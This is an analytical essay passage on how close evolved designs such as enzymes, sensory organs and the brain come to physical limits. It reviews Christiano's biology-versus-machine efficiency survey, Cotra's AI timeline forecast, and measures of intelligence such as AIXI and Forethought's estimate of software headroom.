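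The memory problem also applies only to chips that keep most of their data outside the processor. Hardware that stored each connection where it was used could avoid much of this problem. Power would not be an obstacle if such hardware matched the brain's efficiency, because 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, about as much as one rack of Rubin chips uses.

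## Why evolution leaves some designs far from the limit

Some evolved designs are much closer to their limits than others. Aircraft have carried 37,000 times as much as an eagle can, but no detector could register much more than three times as many photons as the human eye. To judge how close the brain is to its limit, we need to know why evolved designs differ so much.

An evolved design tends to end up near a physical limit if a series of small changes leads there and each change increases the number of surviving offspring. It tends to stop short if the changes spread too slowly, if the route passes through worse designs, if organisms can't make the necessary materials, or if further improvement brings no benefit.

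Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that evolution falls short because selection is weak and slow, every new design starts as an accidental change to an old one, and evolution rarely finds changes that help only in combination.

### How fast a useful mutation spreads

A new mutation starts in one individual. If carriers leave a fraction s more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. In a population of N, that ratio starts at about 1/N and has to reach about N before nearly everyone is a carrier. It therefore has to grow by a factor of N², which takes roughly:

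generations = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

| Advantage (s) | Population of 100,000 | Population of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 768 | 921 |
| 1% | 2,303 | 2,763 |
| 0.1% | 23,026 | 27,631 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large. Their figure of 768 generations for it to spread through a population of 100,000 matches the formula, but their figure of 2,763 for a population of a million is the result for a 1% advantage. The correct figure is 921, which at 25 years per generation is about 23,000 years instead of 69,000. The time triples if the advantage is cut to a third, but grows by only a fifth if the population is ten times as large.

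Most useful mutations disappear before they spread, because a few unlucky deaths can eliminate a mutation that has only a few carriers. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of spreading at 6% for a mutation with a 3% advantage, so it would have to arise about 17 times, on average, before it spread.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a paper on when medicine could improve on human biology, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) calculate how long a mutation takes to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. It takes 92 generations with a 10% advantage and 9,200 with a 0.1% advantage. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that it helps only people with two copies, but their figures fit a mutation that helps people with just one. A recessive mutation would take far longer to spread, because at a frequency of 0.01% only about one person in 100 million has two copies. They also cite a review of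 field studies which found that selection on most traits is fairly weak, so the longer times are more typical.

Selection also has to remove harmful mutations. If copying errors add ten copies of a harmful mutation each generation, ten copies must disappear to keep the number steady, although one death can remove several harmful mutations at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is the standard explanation for why humans have lost many of the smell genes that chimpanzees still have. Those genes were useful, but not useful enough for selection to preserve them.

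Slow selection is a poor explanation for the shortcomings of ancient designs. Bacteria that divide every hour go through 921 generations in less than six weeks, and bacteria have been photosynthesising for more than two billion years. Enzymes as old as rubisco have therefore had time to gain almost any improvement that could evolve through small, useful steps. Slow selection better explains the shortcomings of recent features in slow-breeding animals, such as the human capacity for abstract thought.

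### Starting from existing designs

The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. In a giraffe, the two are close together at the top of the neck, but the nerve runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and comes back up. *A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012) puts its length at nearly 5 metres in the tallest giraffes.

In fish, the equivalent of the recurrent laryngeal nerve takes a direct route to the gills. In the embryos of land vertebrates, the nerve forms behind the arteries before the neck develops. As the neck grows, the heart moves down into the chest and drags the nerve with it. According to Wedel, no known land vertebrate has evolved a direct route, even those with long necks. Fewer than 1% of people have a direct nerve on the right side, and in those people an artery has also developed abnormally. There may be no simple mutation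 that shortens the nerve without changing anything else.

The nerve's detour probably harms the giraffe little. Yudkowsky and Soares say signals take 10 to 20 times as long as necessary, but Wedel notes that giraffes partly compensate with thicker, better-insulated nerve fibres, which carry signals faster. At 100 metres per second, which is fast for a nerve, a signal covers 5 metres in a twentieth of a second. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that few giraffes die because of the delay. The nerve is good evidence that evolution can't easily change a basic layout, but weak evidence that it leaves large losses in performance uncorrected.

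The vertebrate eye also has an awkward layout. Its nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensing cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, with the fibres behind the cells, and have no blind spot. Yet people can compare dim flashes almost as well as photon noise allows, so an awkward layout doesn't necessarily mean poor performance.

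### Changes that help only together

Evolution can produce very complicated things if each step is useful by itself, but it has much more trouble with changes that are useless or harmful until they are all present. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine five genes that help only in combination, each carried by 10% of a population. Only one individual in 100,000 would have all five, and its offspring would probably not inherit the full set.

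Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that the human appendix persists for a similar reason. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous infection. Evolution would have to shrink it gradually, passing through that more dangerous stage, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step.

Evolution can miss a better protein when reaching it takes two changes that are each harmful alone. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go?*, describe a protein in which a negatively charged amino acid attracts a positively charged one. Replacing either with an uncharged amino acid makes the protein worse, but replacing both can restore or even improve it. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes, 16 million double changes and about 31 billion triple changes. With ten changes, there are more combinations than bacteria on Earth. Kell and Roberts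 expect the untested combinations to include proteins much better than any yet found.

Yudkowsky and Soares use wheels as their main example. They count only three cases of freely rotating wheels evolving. One is in the enzyme ATP synthase, and the other two drive the tails that bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) use to swim. All three are molecular machines, and no animal has wheels.

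Two common explanations for why animals don't have wheels are that wheels are of little use without roads and that a living wheel would twist its own blood vessels. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the first that wheels could have many uses besides travel, and that engineers put wheels on the feet of some legged robots. This is a good answer. But they accept that molecular wheels avoid the second problem because these contain no cells to feed or replace. An engineer would also struggle to build a wheel from living tissue. So animals lack wheels partly because their bodies have to grow and repair themselves, which a car doesn't have to do.

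People can also easily underestimate what evolution can do gradually. C4 photosynthesis has evolved many times, even though the changes it requires seem to help only together, so there must be a route whose intermediate stages are at least tolerable.

### Materials that organisms can't make

Evolution cannot produce some designs, however long it continues. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that cells build things from proteins in water, using fairly weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about 20 times the energy a cell gets from splitting one ATP molecule. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into solid metal. An animal therefore couldn't evolve a titanium skeleton even if it would benefit from one.

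Machines do so well on peak performance partly because they can use materials and temperatures that organisms can't. A jet engine needs metals that stay strong at temperatures that would destroy living tissue, and the best light detectors need superconductors cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that proteins are easy to evolve partly because they are weak. Strong bonds link the amino acids in a chain, but the forces that fold the chain are at least ten times weaker, and perhaps hundreds or thousands. A mutation can therefore alter the protein's shape slightly and occasionally improve it. In a more rigid material, fewer small changes would produce anything useful. Organisms do use proteins to assemble some stronger materials, such as bone and wood.

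Freitas tried to calculate what a designer could do without these restrictions by designing an artificial red blood cell. He estimated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural red cell, which is plausible as far as storage is concerned. Oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres is well over a thousand times as concentrated as it is in a full red cell, so the device could use most of its volume for other parts and still hold far more oxygen.

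Those other parts are much less certain. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) describes a device made of 18 billion precisely arranged atoms, with pumps, chemical and pressure sensors, and a computer. The calculation doesn't show that anyone could assemble such a device or that its parts would work together in the bloodstream. Legged robots give reason for caution, because they have better parts than animals on several measures but still run worse over rough ground.

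The cargo aircraft flew, so we know the headroom for carrying loads through the air is at least 37,000. Freitas's design doesn't raise the proven minimum for delivering oxygen until someone builds it or an equally good one.

### How close enzymes come to their limit

The senses that work near physical limits and the fastest enzymes are possible evidence that evolution does better than these examples suggest. Enzymes are an especially good test because biochemists have measured thousands of them.

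An enzyme can't process molecules faster than they reach it. When molecules are scarce, its speed depends on the ratio kcat/KM, which diffusion limits to about 10⁸–10¹⁰ per molar per second. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar, is close to this limit (Labourel and Rajon, *Resource Uptake and the Evolution of Moderately Efficient Enzymes*). *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane* (Juretić and Bruvo Mađarić, 2026) reports that some bacterial and human enzymes also approach physical limits.

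But these enzymes are exceptional. *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011) collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found that the typical one falls far short of the limit. The table also includes kcat, the number of reactions per second when the molecules an enzyme acts on are plentiful. Its limit comes from BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

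| Measure | Typical enzyme | Approximate limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| kcat (per second) | 10 | 10⁶–10⁷ | 10⁵–10⁶ |
| kcat/KM (per molar per second) | 10⁵ | 10⁸–10¹⁰ | 10³–10⁵ |

One likely reason is that many enzymes are under little pressure to improve. According to BioNumbers, enzymes that process carbohydrates and energy have a median rate of 79 reactions per second, compared with 2.5 for those in secondary metabolism, which makes substances a cell doesn't need for basic growth. Bar-Even and colleagues also found signs that chemistry constrains enzymes, which seem to have more difficulty binding small molecules tightly than larger ones.

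Labourel and Rajon used a mathematical model of cells that compete for nutrients to study how selection acts on enzymes. In the model, improving a poor enzyme helps the cell a great deal at first, but the benefit levels off because nutrients can enter the cell only so fast. Selection for a better enzyme then becomes too weak to overcome random mutations, most of them slightly harmful, and the enzyme stops improving. Cells may also compensate for slow enzymes by making more of them.

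The question is still open. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* finds patterns in enzyme sequences that suggest many enzymes are still evolving to become more efficient. Each explanation could be right for some enzymes.

If the benefit does level off, an enzyme with a headroom of 1,000 isn't necessarily a bad design for the cell, which might grow hardly any faster with a perfect one. A chemist who wants more product from each gram of enzyme could still benefit from the headroom. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* describes how researchers greatly improved a weak enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium through laboratory evolution. In the bacterium, a partner enzyme makes the weak one more active and helps the cell control its output, so the enzyme's weakness on its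 own may be part of a sensible design.

### The best available compromise

Organisms also have to do many things at once, and the best design for one task is rarely the best for another. For example, a bird's beak can't be ideal for both probing flowers and cracking hard seeds. A design is **Pareto-optimal** if no available alternative does better at one task without doing worse at another.

Suppose an animal performs each task worse the more its body differs from the ideal body for that task. If we plot bodies by their measurements, the best compromises between two tasks lie on a line between the two ideals. With three tasks, they fill a triangle. Darwin's ground finches in the Galápagos fit such a triangle. Species at the three corners probe for nectar and insects, crack large seeds or eat small ones. Bacteria show a similar pattern when they divide their protein production between growing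 quickly and surviving stress.

Shared ancestry and the way bodies develop can also produce patterns like these, so the patterns don't prove that selection has found the best compromises. Even if it has, a Pareto-optimal design is only optimal among the designs evolution could reach. The finch with the strongest beak may be the best possible seed-cracker among finches, but a steel nutcracker is stronger. An organism can therefore be the best available compromise and still be very far from the physical limit on any one task.

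### Which causes apply to the brain

Bostrom and Sandberg ask of any proposed improvement to the human body why people haven't already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs:** the improvement used to cost too much, but conditions are now different.
- **Different goals:** people value the result, but it doesn't help them to have more surviving descendants.
- **Evolutionary restrictions:** evolution couldn't produce the improvement, or hasn't had time to.

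If none of these applies, they advise suspecting a hidden drawback. Crops show why the first two matter. Upper leaves that shade competitors can help a plant reproduce but reduce a farmer's harvest, so a crop is inefficient partly because we judge it by its harvest, which selection didn't favour.

The explanation that trade-offs have changed fits the brain especially well. Kokotajlo's reasons why evolution didn't build a bigger brain included its energy needs, the difficulty of birth and the dangers of a long childhood, all of which matter less today. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. Walking upright limits the size of the birth canal, and so of a baby's head.

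| Constraint on the brain | People today | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limited energy | Plentiful food in rich countries | A data centre can supply millions of watts |
| Size at birth | Caesarean sections help | Doesn't apply |
| Risks of a long childhood | Much lower than in the past | Developers can copy a trained system |
| Little time to adapt to new tasks | Still applies | Developers can train directly for the task |

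The last row concerns skills such as reading and mathematics. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. Even if being good at reading and writing had given people a 3% advantage, a new mutation that improved those skills would have needed about 921 generations to spread through a million people. Hunter-gatherers also seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten. Selection is therefore unlikely to have brought the brain close to its limit in algebra or programming.

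The difference between evolution's goals and ours probably matters too. Exceptional mathematical ability doesn't necessarily lead to more children, and a person who concentrated too hard on an abstract problem might once have missed a predator. Evolution is also restricted in what it can build. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely, for example, that it could ever have added silicon chips to the brain, however useful they might have been.

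These are good reasons to expect some room above human intelligence, but we can't tell from them how much. Bostrom and Sandberg mainly discuss modest changes, such as slightly more brain growth before or after birth. The correlation they cite between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.33, so size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ability between people. Removing the limit on head size might therefore raise intelligence less than we would expect from how severe that limit is.

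These causes also don't apply equally to everything the brain does. Animals have depended on vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had far longer to refine them than to refine mathematical ability. If time and steady selection bring designs closer to their limits, the brain should have more room for improvement in its newer skills than in its older ones.

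## What the spread of gaps does and does not show

Machines usually beat organisms on peak performance, are about as good on running efficiency, and are much worse on build cost. For each case, the table gives one gap per kind of measure, with a middle figure where estimates vary and a dash where there is no usable figure.

| Case | Peak performance | Running efficiency | Build cost |
|---|---|---|---|
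| Capturing sunlight | – | 16 | 0.001 |
| Making ammonia | 100,000 (output per hectare) | 2.5 | – |
| Flying, large aircraft | 37,000 (load) | 1.8 | – |
| Flying, insect size | 0.003 (endurance) | – | – |
| Moving on legs | 0.3 (top speed) | 2 | – |
| Detecting light | 3 (share of photons) | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Detecting sound | 3 (faintest pressure) | – | – |
| Detecting scent | 0.001 (a moth's own species) | – | – |
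| Sensing magnetic fields | 50 million (weakest field) | – | – |
| Logic gates and ribosomes | 20 million (speed) | 0.00002 | – |
| Chips and brains | 1 million (signal speed) | 0.14 | 0.00003 |
| **Median** | about 300 | 1.8 | 0.00003 |
| **Range** | 0.001 to 50 million | 0.00002 to 16 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |

Even within a single row, which design is better often depends on the measure. A chip sends signals a million times as fast as a brain, but does about a seventh as much computing per joule and takes about 30,000 times as much energy to make. A solar panel stores more of the year's sunlight than a crop does, but takes about 700 times as long as a fast-growing water plant to capture as much energy as went into making it.

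The medians are less informative than they look. The peak-performance median of 300 is halfway, in orders of magnitude, between the two middle values, 3 and 37,000, and no case is close to it. The build-cost column has only three entries, and the one for chips would fall to about five billionths if they had to match the brain's memory as well as its computing speed.

### Christiano's survey

Christiano's survey gives a different impression, because it mostly compares the energy or mass needed for a given level of performance. He concluded that machines are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than their biological counterparts, and cost a further two to four orders of magnitude more to make. He found the gap "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent".

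His summary has nine rows. The last column adds corrections and newer machines.

| Machine and measure | Christiano's estimate (orders of magnitude) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, energy use | 3 worse | 1–2 worse |
| Artificial heart, energy use | 1–2 worse | about equal |
| Solar power, efficiency | 1 better | 1 better |
| Solar power, payback time | 4 worse | 3 worse |
| Chemical energy storage, payback time | 2 worse | 3 worse |
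| Chip, operations per watt | 1–2 worse | 1 worse |
| Chip, manufacturing energy | 4 worse | 4–5 worse |
| Light detector, performance for its power | 3–4 worse | 1–2 worse |
| Locomotion, energy use | 2 worse | slightly better |

The dialysis row shows how much one guess can change the estimated gap. A dialysis machine draws 2–3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which Christiano averaged to 170 watts. He didn't know how much energy kidneys use, so he assumed their share of the body's 80 watts matched their share of its weight, about 0.5%. That gave roughly 0.5 watts, which meant the machine used 340 times as much energy as the kidneys. But kidneys are among the most active tissues in the body and use 7–10% of its resting energy, or 6–8 watts, which reduces the gap to 20 to 30 times.

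However, conventional dialysis removes only about a tenth as much waste as healthy kidneys. Per unit of waste, the machine is still at least a hundred times worse, so Christiano's answer may have been roughly right for the wrong reason.

The heart row has a similar problem. Christiano assumed that a heart uses 2.5 watts and an artificial one uses less than 50 watts. But a resting heart uses about 7 watts, and modern pumps that take over the work of its left side use around 5 watts.

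For energy storage, he compared the liver, which turns sugar into fat, with equipment that turns electricity into liquefied methane. He estimated that the equipment must run for 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, and the liver for 12 hours. The difference is a factor of about 1,700, or three orders of magnitude, although his summary lists two. He may have reduced it because he thought the comparison was unfair to the equipment, since electricity is more useful than sugar.

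No calculation supports the locomotion row. Christiano's notes compare a 20-kilogram robot arm that lifts 5 kilograms with a 4-kilogram human arm that lifts 20 kilograms. The human arm lifts 20 times as much per kilogram of its own weight, but this comparison doesn't measure energy use. A long-range airliner and the walking robot Ranger are both about twice as energy-efficient as the animals they resemble.

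His solar efficiency row holds up well. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, the world's solar installations absorb about 1,200 gigawatts of sunlight and turn 240 of that into electricity. That is an efficiency of 20% for panels in ordinary use, compared with 1% or less for most crops over a year.

With these changes, evolution's median advantage in the six rows on running efficiency falls from a factor of nearly 100 to about three. Some of the drop comes from correcting errors and some from better chips and cameras. In the three rows on payback and manufacturing, evolution's advantage is still a factor of 1,000 or more.

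Christiano wanted a more representative sample for his survey, though he wasn't sure what "representative" would mean here, and a better idea of how often machines are more than three orders of magnitude worse. He also had little confidence in his figures for the energy needed to build organs, but he argued that they were unlikely to be more than ten times too low, because predators are said to recover about a tenth of the energy their prey consumed.

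### How Cotra used the survey

The survey was one of Cotra's reasons for assuming that human-level AI would need ten times as many operations per second as the brain. If engineers trail evolution by a similar factor in most fields, the gaps in other fields can be used to estimate how much less efficiently a neural network built with 2020 methods would use its operations than the brain does.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Cotra's reasoning in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Besides Christiano's survey, Cotra considered how impressive existing systems seemed compared with animals. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. Cotra also weighed evolution's long head start against engineers' ability to plan and to copy nature. An AI that does office work doesn't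 need every skill that helped our ancestors survive, and Cotra guessed that this would reduce the requirement tenfold.

Cotra took the survey as a reason to increase the central estimate tenfold and to widen the uncertainty around it, adding two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation.

The survey also affected another of Cotra's estimates, based on the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. This is about 10²⁴ operations, only ten times as many as AlphaStar's training took. Epoch AI explains that Cotra thought such estimates were far too low, partly because the things people build usually compare poorly with their natural counterparts. Cotra raised the central estimate to about 10²⁸ and gave this approach a weight of only 5%.

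The tenfold increase probably made little difference to the forecast compared with the other uncertainties. In Cotra's model, a network that does ten times as many operations has ten times as many parameters and needs about 10⁰·⁸ times as much training data, so training it takes 10 × 10⁰·⁸, or about 63, times as much computation. At the rates of progress Cotra assumed, making up that factor would take three to five years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for training span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

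Cotra forecast that transformative AI, meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, would arrive around 2050. In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that this date no longer looked plausible. He attributed the error mainly to underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had relied largely on one study of image recognition and expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. As a result, effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

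Alexander found that the comparisons with biology made little difference to the forecast. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the answer. With the actual growth rates, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI in about 2030. At those rates, the world makes up a factor of 63 in less than two years. So neither the original forecast's error nor the corrected model's better date is evidence about whether the gap between evolution and engineering is steady.

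### Is there a steady gap?

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that computers and brains use computation as differently as they use energy, so the amount of computation in the brain is little help in estimating how much an AI needs. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take power consumption seriously if AI improved systematically with it, as it does with computation. His reply is a good reason to measure computation, but it doesn't imply that the gap is the same in every field.

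The most detailed criticism of the steady gap came from a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky's December 2025 criticism of Open Philanthropy. The commenter broadly supported Cotra's method, defending it as the least bad way to predict when advanced AI will arrive, but admitted that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". The commenter was worried about the assumption that the gap is about the same in different fields at any given time. The evidence for this assumption was an eight-page document, and the commenter couldn't have worked out from it which measures to choose for a new case.

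The commenter wanted clearer rules for choosing measures, more cases and more precise estimates. Cotra's supporters would also need to explain why they compare a brain with a neural network in use, rather than the computation each needs to learn. The choice greatly affects the size of the gap. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. But in use, the brain's energy advantage over a modern data centre may be only about sevenfold.

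The commenter also sketched a theory that could justify a steady gap. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, their results might depend mainly on how thoroughly each has searched, whatever the field. This could hold only for measures that both have optimized, and it can't hold near a physical limit. The best ammonia factories, for example, use only 1.5 times the theoretical minimum energy, so further search can't improve them much.

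The commenter also suggested repeating the survey for 1950 and 2000. If the theory is right, the gaps at each date should be similar across fields, and machines should have improved at similar rates. The table applies this test to running efficiency in three fields.

| Comparison | About 1950 | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia factory ÷ nitrogenase | 1.1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Solar panel making fuel ÷ crops | 5 | 10 | 19 |
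| Computer ÷ brain | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |

The first computer is ENIAC, completed in 1945, which did about 5,000 additions a second on roughly 150 kilowatts. The second is a Celeron desktop processor, for which Christiano gives 500 million operations a second on 20 watts. The third is a data centre full of Rubin chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. The solar figures start with the first practical silicon cell, which was 6% efficient in 1954, and include an assumed efficiency of about 13% for ordinary panels in 2000.

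The gaps spanned about 16 orders of magnitude in 1950 and seven in 2000, and they span just under three now. Since 1950, ammonia factories have become about twice as efficient and solar cells about four times as efficient, while computers have improved by a factor of tens of trillions. Newer chips use less precise numbers, which exaggerates their progress, but only by an order of magnitude or two. The gaps in Christiano's survey looked consistent partly because computers had nearly caught up by the time he made it.

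Leaving out ammonia and sunlight, which both have nearby physical limits, would preserve the steady gap, but the rule would then apply only to fields whose limits we already knew to be distant. To use it for the brain, we would first have to know how far the brain is from its limit, which is what we are trying to find out.

### Which cases people compare

Any such survey leaves out some of the areas where evolved designs are furthest ahead, because engineers haven't tried to match them. Christiano notes that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to a patient, so few companies invest in one. Nobody understands many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them, and he thought the reproductive system would be especially difficult.

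The comparison also leaves out some of engineering's biggest wins. No animal communicates by radio or runs on nuclear power, so we have no evolved performance to divide by. We can't say which omission matters more, so we can't correct the median for them.

People also tend to choose the measure after they know the result. The gap for flying in the first table is based on load. If we use speed in level flight instead, that gap falls from 37,000 to 32, and the median for peak performance drops from about 300 to 10. If we keep load but judge vision by the faintest object that a telescope can photograph, the median rises to about 60,000. All of these choices are defensible. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to fix the measures before collecting the data, as AI Impacts planned to do by asking the same questions about each of its 32 problems.

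The cases aren't independent either. The three largest gaps all come from electronic or quantum devices that cells can't build. Much of the lead of aircraft and ammonia plants comes from their size and from concentrated fuel. Muscle is hard to match in both insect-sized and legged robots. The ten cases therefore contain less information than ten unrelated ones would.

### Predicting a new case

Suppose we wanted to use the ten gaps in peak performance to predict an eleventh, for a task such as jumping. Because the gaps differ so much, it makes sense to work with their logarithms, so that a gap of 1,000 counts as 3 and a gap of 0.001 as −3. The ten logarithms have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. If they follow a bell curve, the standard formula for a range with an 80% chance of containing the next value is:

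2.5 ± 1.38 × 4.0 × √(1 + 1/10) = 2.5 ± 5.8

The factor of 1.38 allows for having only ten cases, and the square root allows for error in the mean. Converted back, the range is from about 0.0005 to over 200 million. A 95% range would be from roughly one ten-millionth to a trillion.

In 2022, engineers in California described a machine that jumps more than 30 metres, roughly ten times as high as the best animal jumpers. This tenfold gap fits the prediction, but almost any other result would fit it too.

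Using running efficiency hardly helps, because the same method applied to its seven gaps gives an 80% range from 0.0002 to a little over 200. Allowing for shared causes makes the prediction for peak performance even less precise. Averaging the related cases leaves only five groups and widens the 80% range to between about 0.000003 and 400 million.

A simpler calculation doesn't need a bell curve. If the new case is like the ten old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all eleven, so it has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of ranking first or last, outside the range seen so far. Even this assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, which is doubtful because thinking is so different from the other tasks.

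### Lower and upper bounds on headroom

The gaps are more useful as separate lower bounds on headroom than as a sample to average, because a lower bound rises above 1 only when the machine outperforms the evolved design. The laws of physics sometimes provide an upper bound too.

| Measure | Minimum headroom, from machines | Maximum headroom, from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photons registered, compared with the eye | 3 | 3.3 |
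| Signal speed, compared with nerves | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| Ammonia per joule, compared with nitrogenase | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Sunlight stored as fuel, compared with crops | 16 | 100 |
| Amino acids joined per joule, compared with ribosomes | 1 | 26 |
| Operations per joule, compared with the brain | 1 | 600,000 |
| Load carried in flight, compared with an eagle | 37,000 | no simple limit |

For photons, signals and ammonia, the two bounds nearly meet, so we know the headroom quite well. For operations per joule, they are almost six orders of magnitude apart, even if we accept the central estimate of the brain's computing power. The chip's gap of 0.14 does not narrow that range, and we cannot infer from the build-cost column how much more cheaply anyone could build a leaf, an eye or a brain.

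More comparisons from other fields would do little to narrow the range for the brain. A computer that did more operations per joule than the brain would raise the lower bound, and a better understanding of how much energy a practical computer must use could reduce the upper bound.

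## From physical performance to intelligence

Even if we knew exactly how many more operations per joule a machine could do than the brain, we wouldn't know how much more it could achieve by thinking. We can measure efficiency in operations per joule, and physics limits how high it can go. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

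### A mathematical definition

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", in the wording quoted by *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its score is:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

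V is the agent's average success at a task, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum covers every task that a computer could in principle simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a 20-bit description about 1 in a million.

Hutter's idealised agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities after each observation, then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It explores only when the information is likely to increase later rewards. A specialised system can still beat AIXI at a particular task, but no agent can do better on average.

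AIXI therefore gives intelligence an upper limit in theory, but we can't use it to calculate headroom because no computer can work out AIXI's score or a person's. The score also can't exceed 1, so if people scored 0.25, the headroom would be at most a factor of 4, however much more a better agent could do in practice. Solar panel efficiency has the same limitation because it can't exceed 100%.

Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights are partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. They add that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to judge a system that has to work in ours.

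They still find the theory useful because it treats intelligence as a continuum. Some programs approximate AIXI and get closer to it with more computation, so nothing in the theory implies that progress must stop at the human level. But for the simplest of these programs, the computation needed for each equal increase in score grows very rapidly. The theory gives us good reason to think that higher intelligence is possible, but we can't use it to determine how much is achievable with the computation available.

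### One quantity or many

Some critics think no single score could measure intelligence correctly. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence is a collection of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but we don't think squirrels are smarter than people.

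Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept that some systems can achieve more goals in more environments than others, but argue that any way of combining these abilities into one number is arbitrary, because another equally plausible way would give a very different result.

Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two tests, while an AI scores 500 on one and 10 on the other. The AI is about five times as good if we average the scores, but only a fifth as good if we compare their lower scores. Real AI systems also have uneven abilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from November 2026 that tested six AI models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities.

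This is a good objection to putting a number on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, but a weaker one to the claim that AI could exceed it by a lot. If the AI in the example had scored 500 and 100, it would be more capable than the person however we combined the scores. An AI that greatly outperformed people at nearly every task would be far more capable by any reasonable measure.

Kelly doubts that any one system could do this, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. He points out that some machines can outrun people and others can outlift them, but no single machine can beat a person at every physical task. However, this trade-off is much less severe for a system that can grow. A data centre can run many specialised programs and choose between them, whereas a brain has to fit all its abilities into one skull.

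Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, since every other physical quantity does, and asks why people couldn't already be at it. But the limit could be far above human intelligence. The speed of light, for example, is finite, and it is three million times the speed of the fastest nerve signals.

### Forethought's estimate for software

Forethought avoided the problem of measuring intelligence by estimating the room for improvement in effective compute instead. Its ceiling for chips came from the Landauer limit. No such law exists for software, so in March 2025 it compared the computation needed to train an AI with the computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns:

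- Human learning over a lifetime: 10²⁴ FLOP
- Training GPT-6, by assumption: 10²⁹ FLOP
- Improvement needed to match human learning: 10⁵
- Further improvement possible beyond the brain: 10⁴ to 10¹⁰
- Total: 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹²

The comparison assumes that one of GPT-6's operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. The total gap is 12 orders of magnitude, but AI would need the first five just to match people. The room for improvement beyond the brain is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of seven.

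Forethought gives several reasons to expect this headroom. One is that the brain is undertrained. AI developers have found that larger networks need more data to make full use of their size, and a person gets very little experience for a network with as many connections as the brain. People also spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. The brain can use only learning methods that work in living tissue, and people can share what they learn only through language. People also differ a lot in ability, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search.

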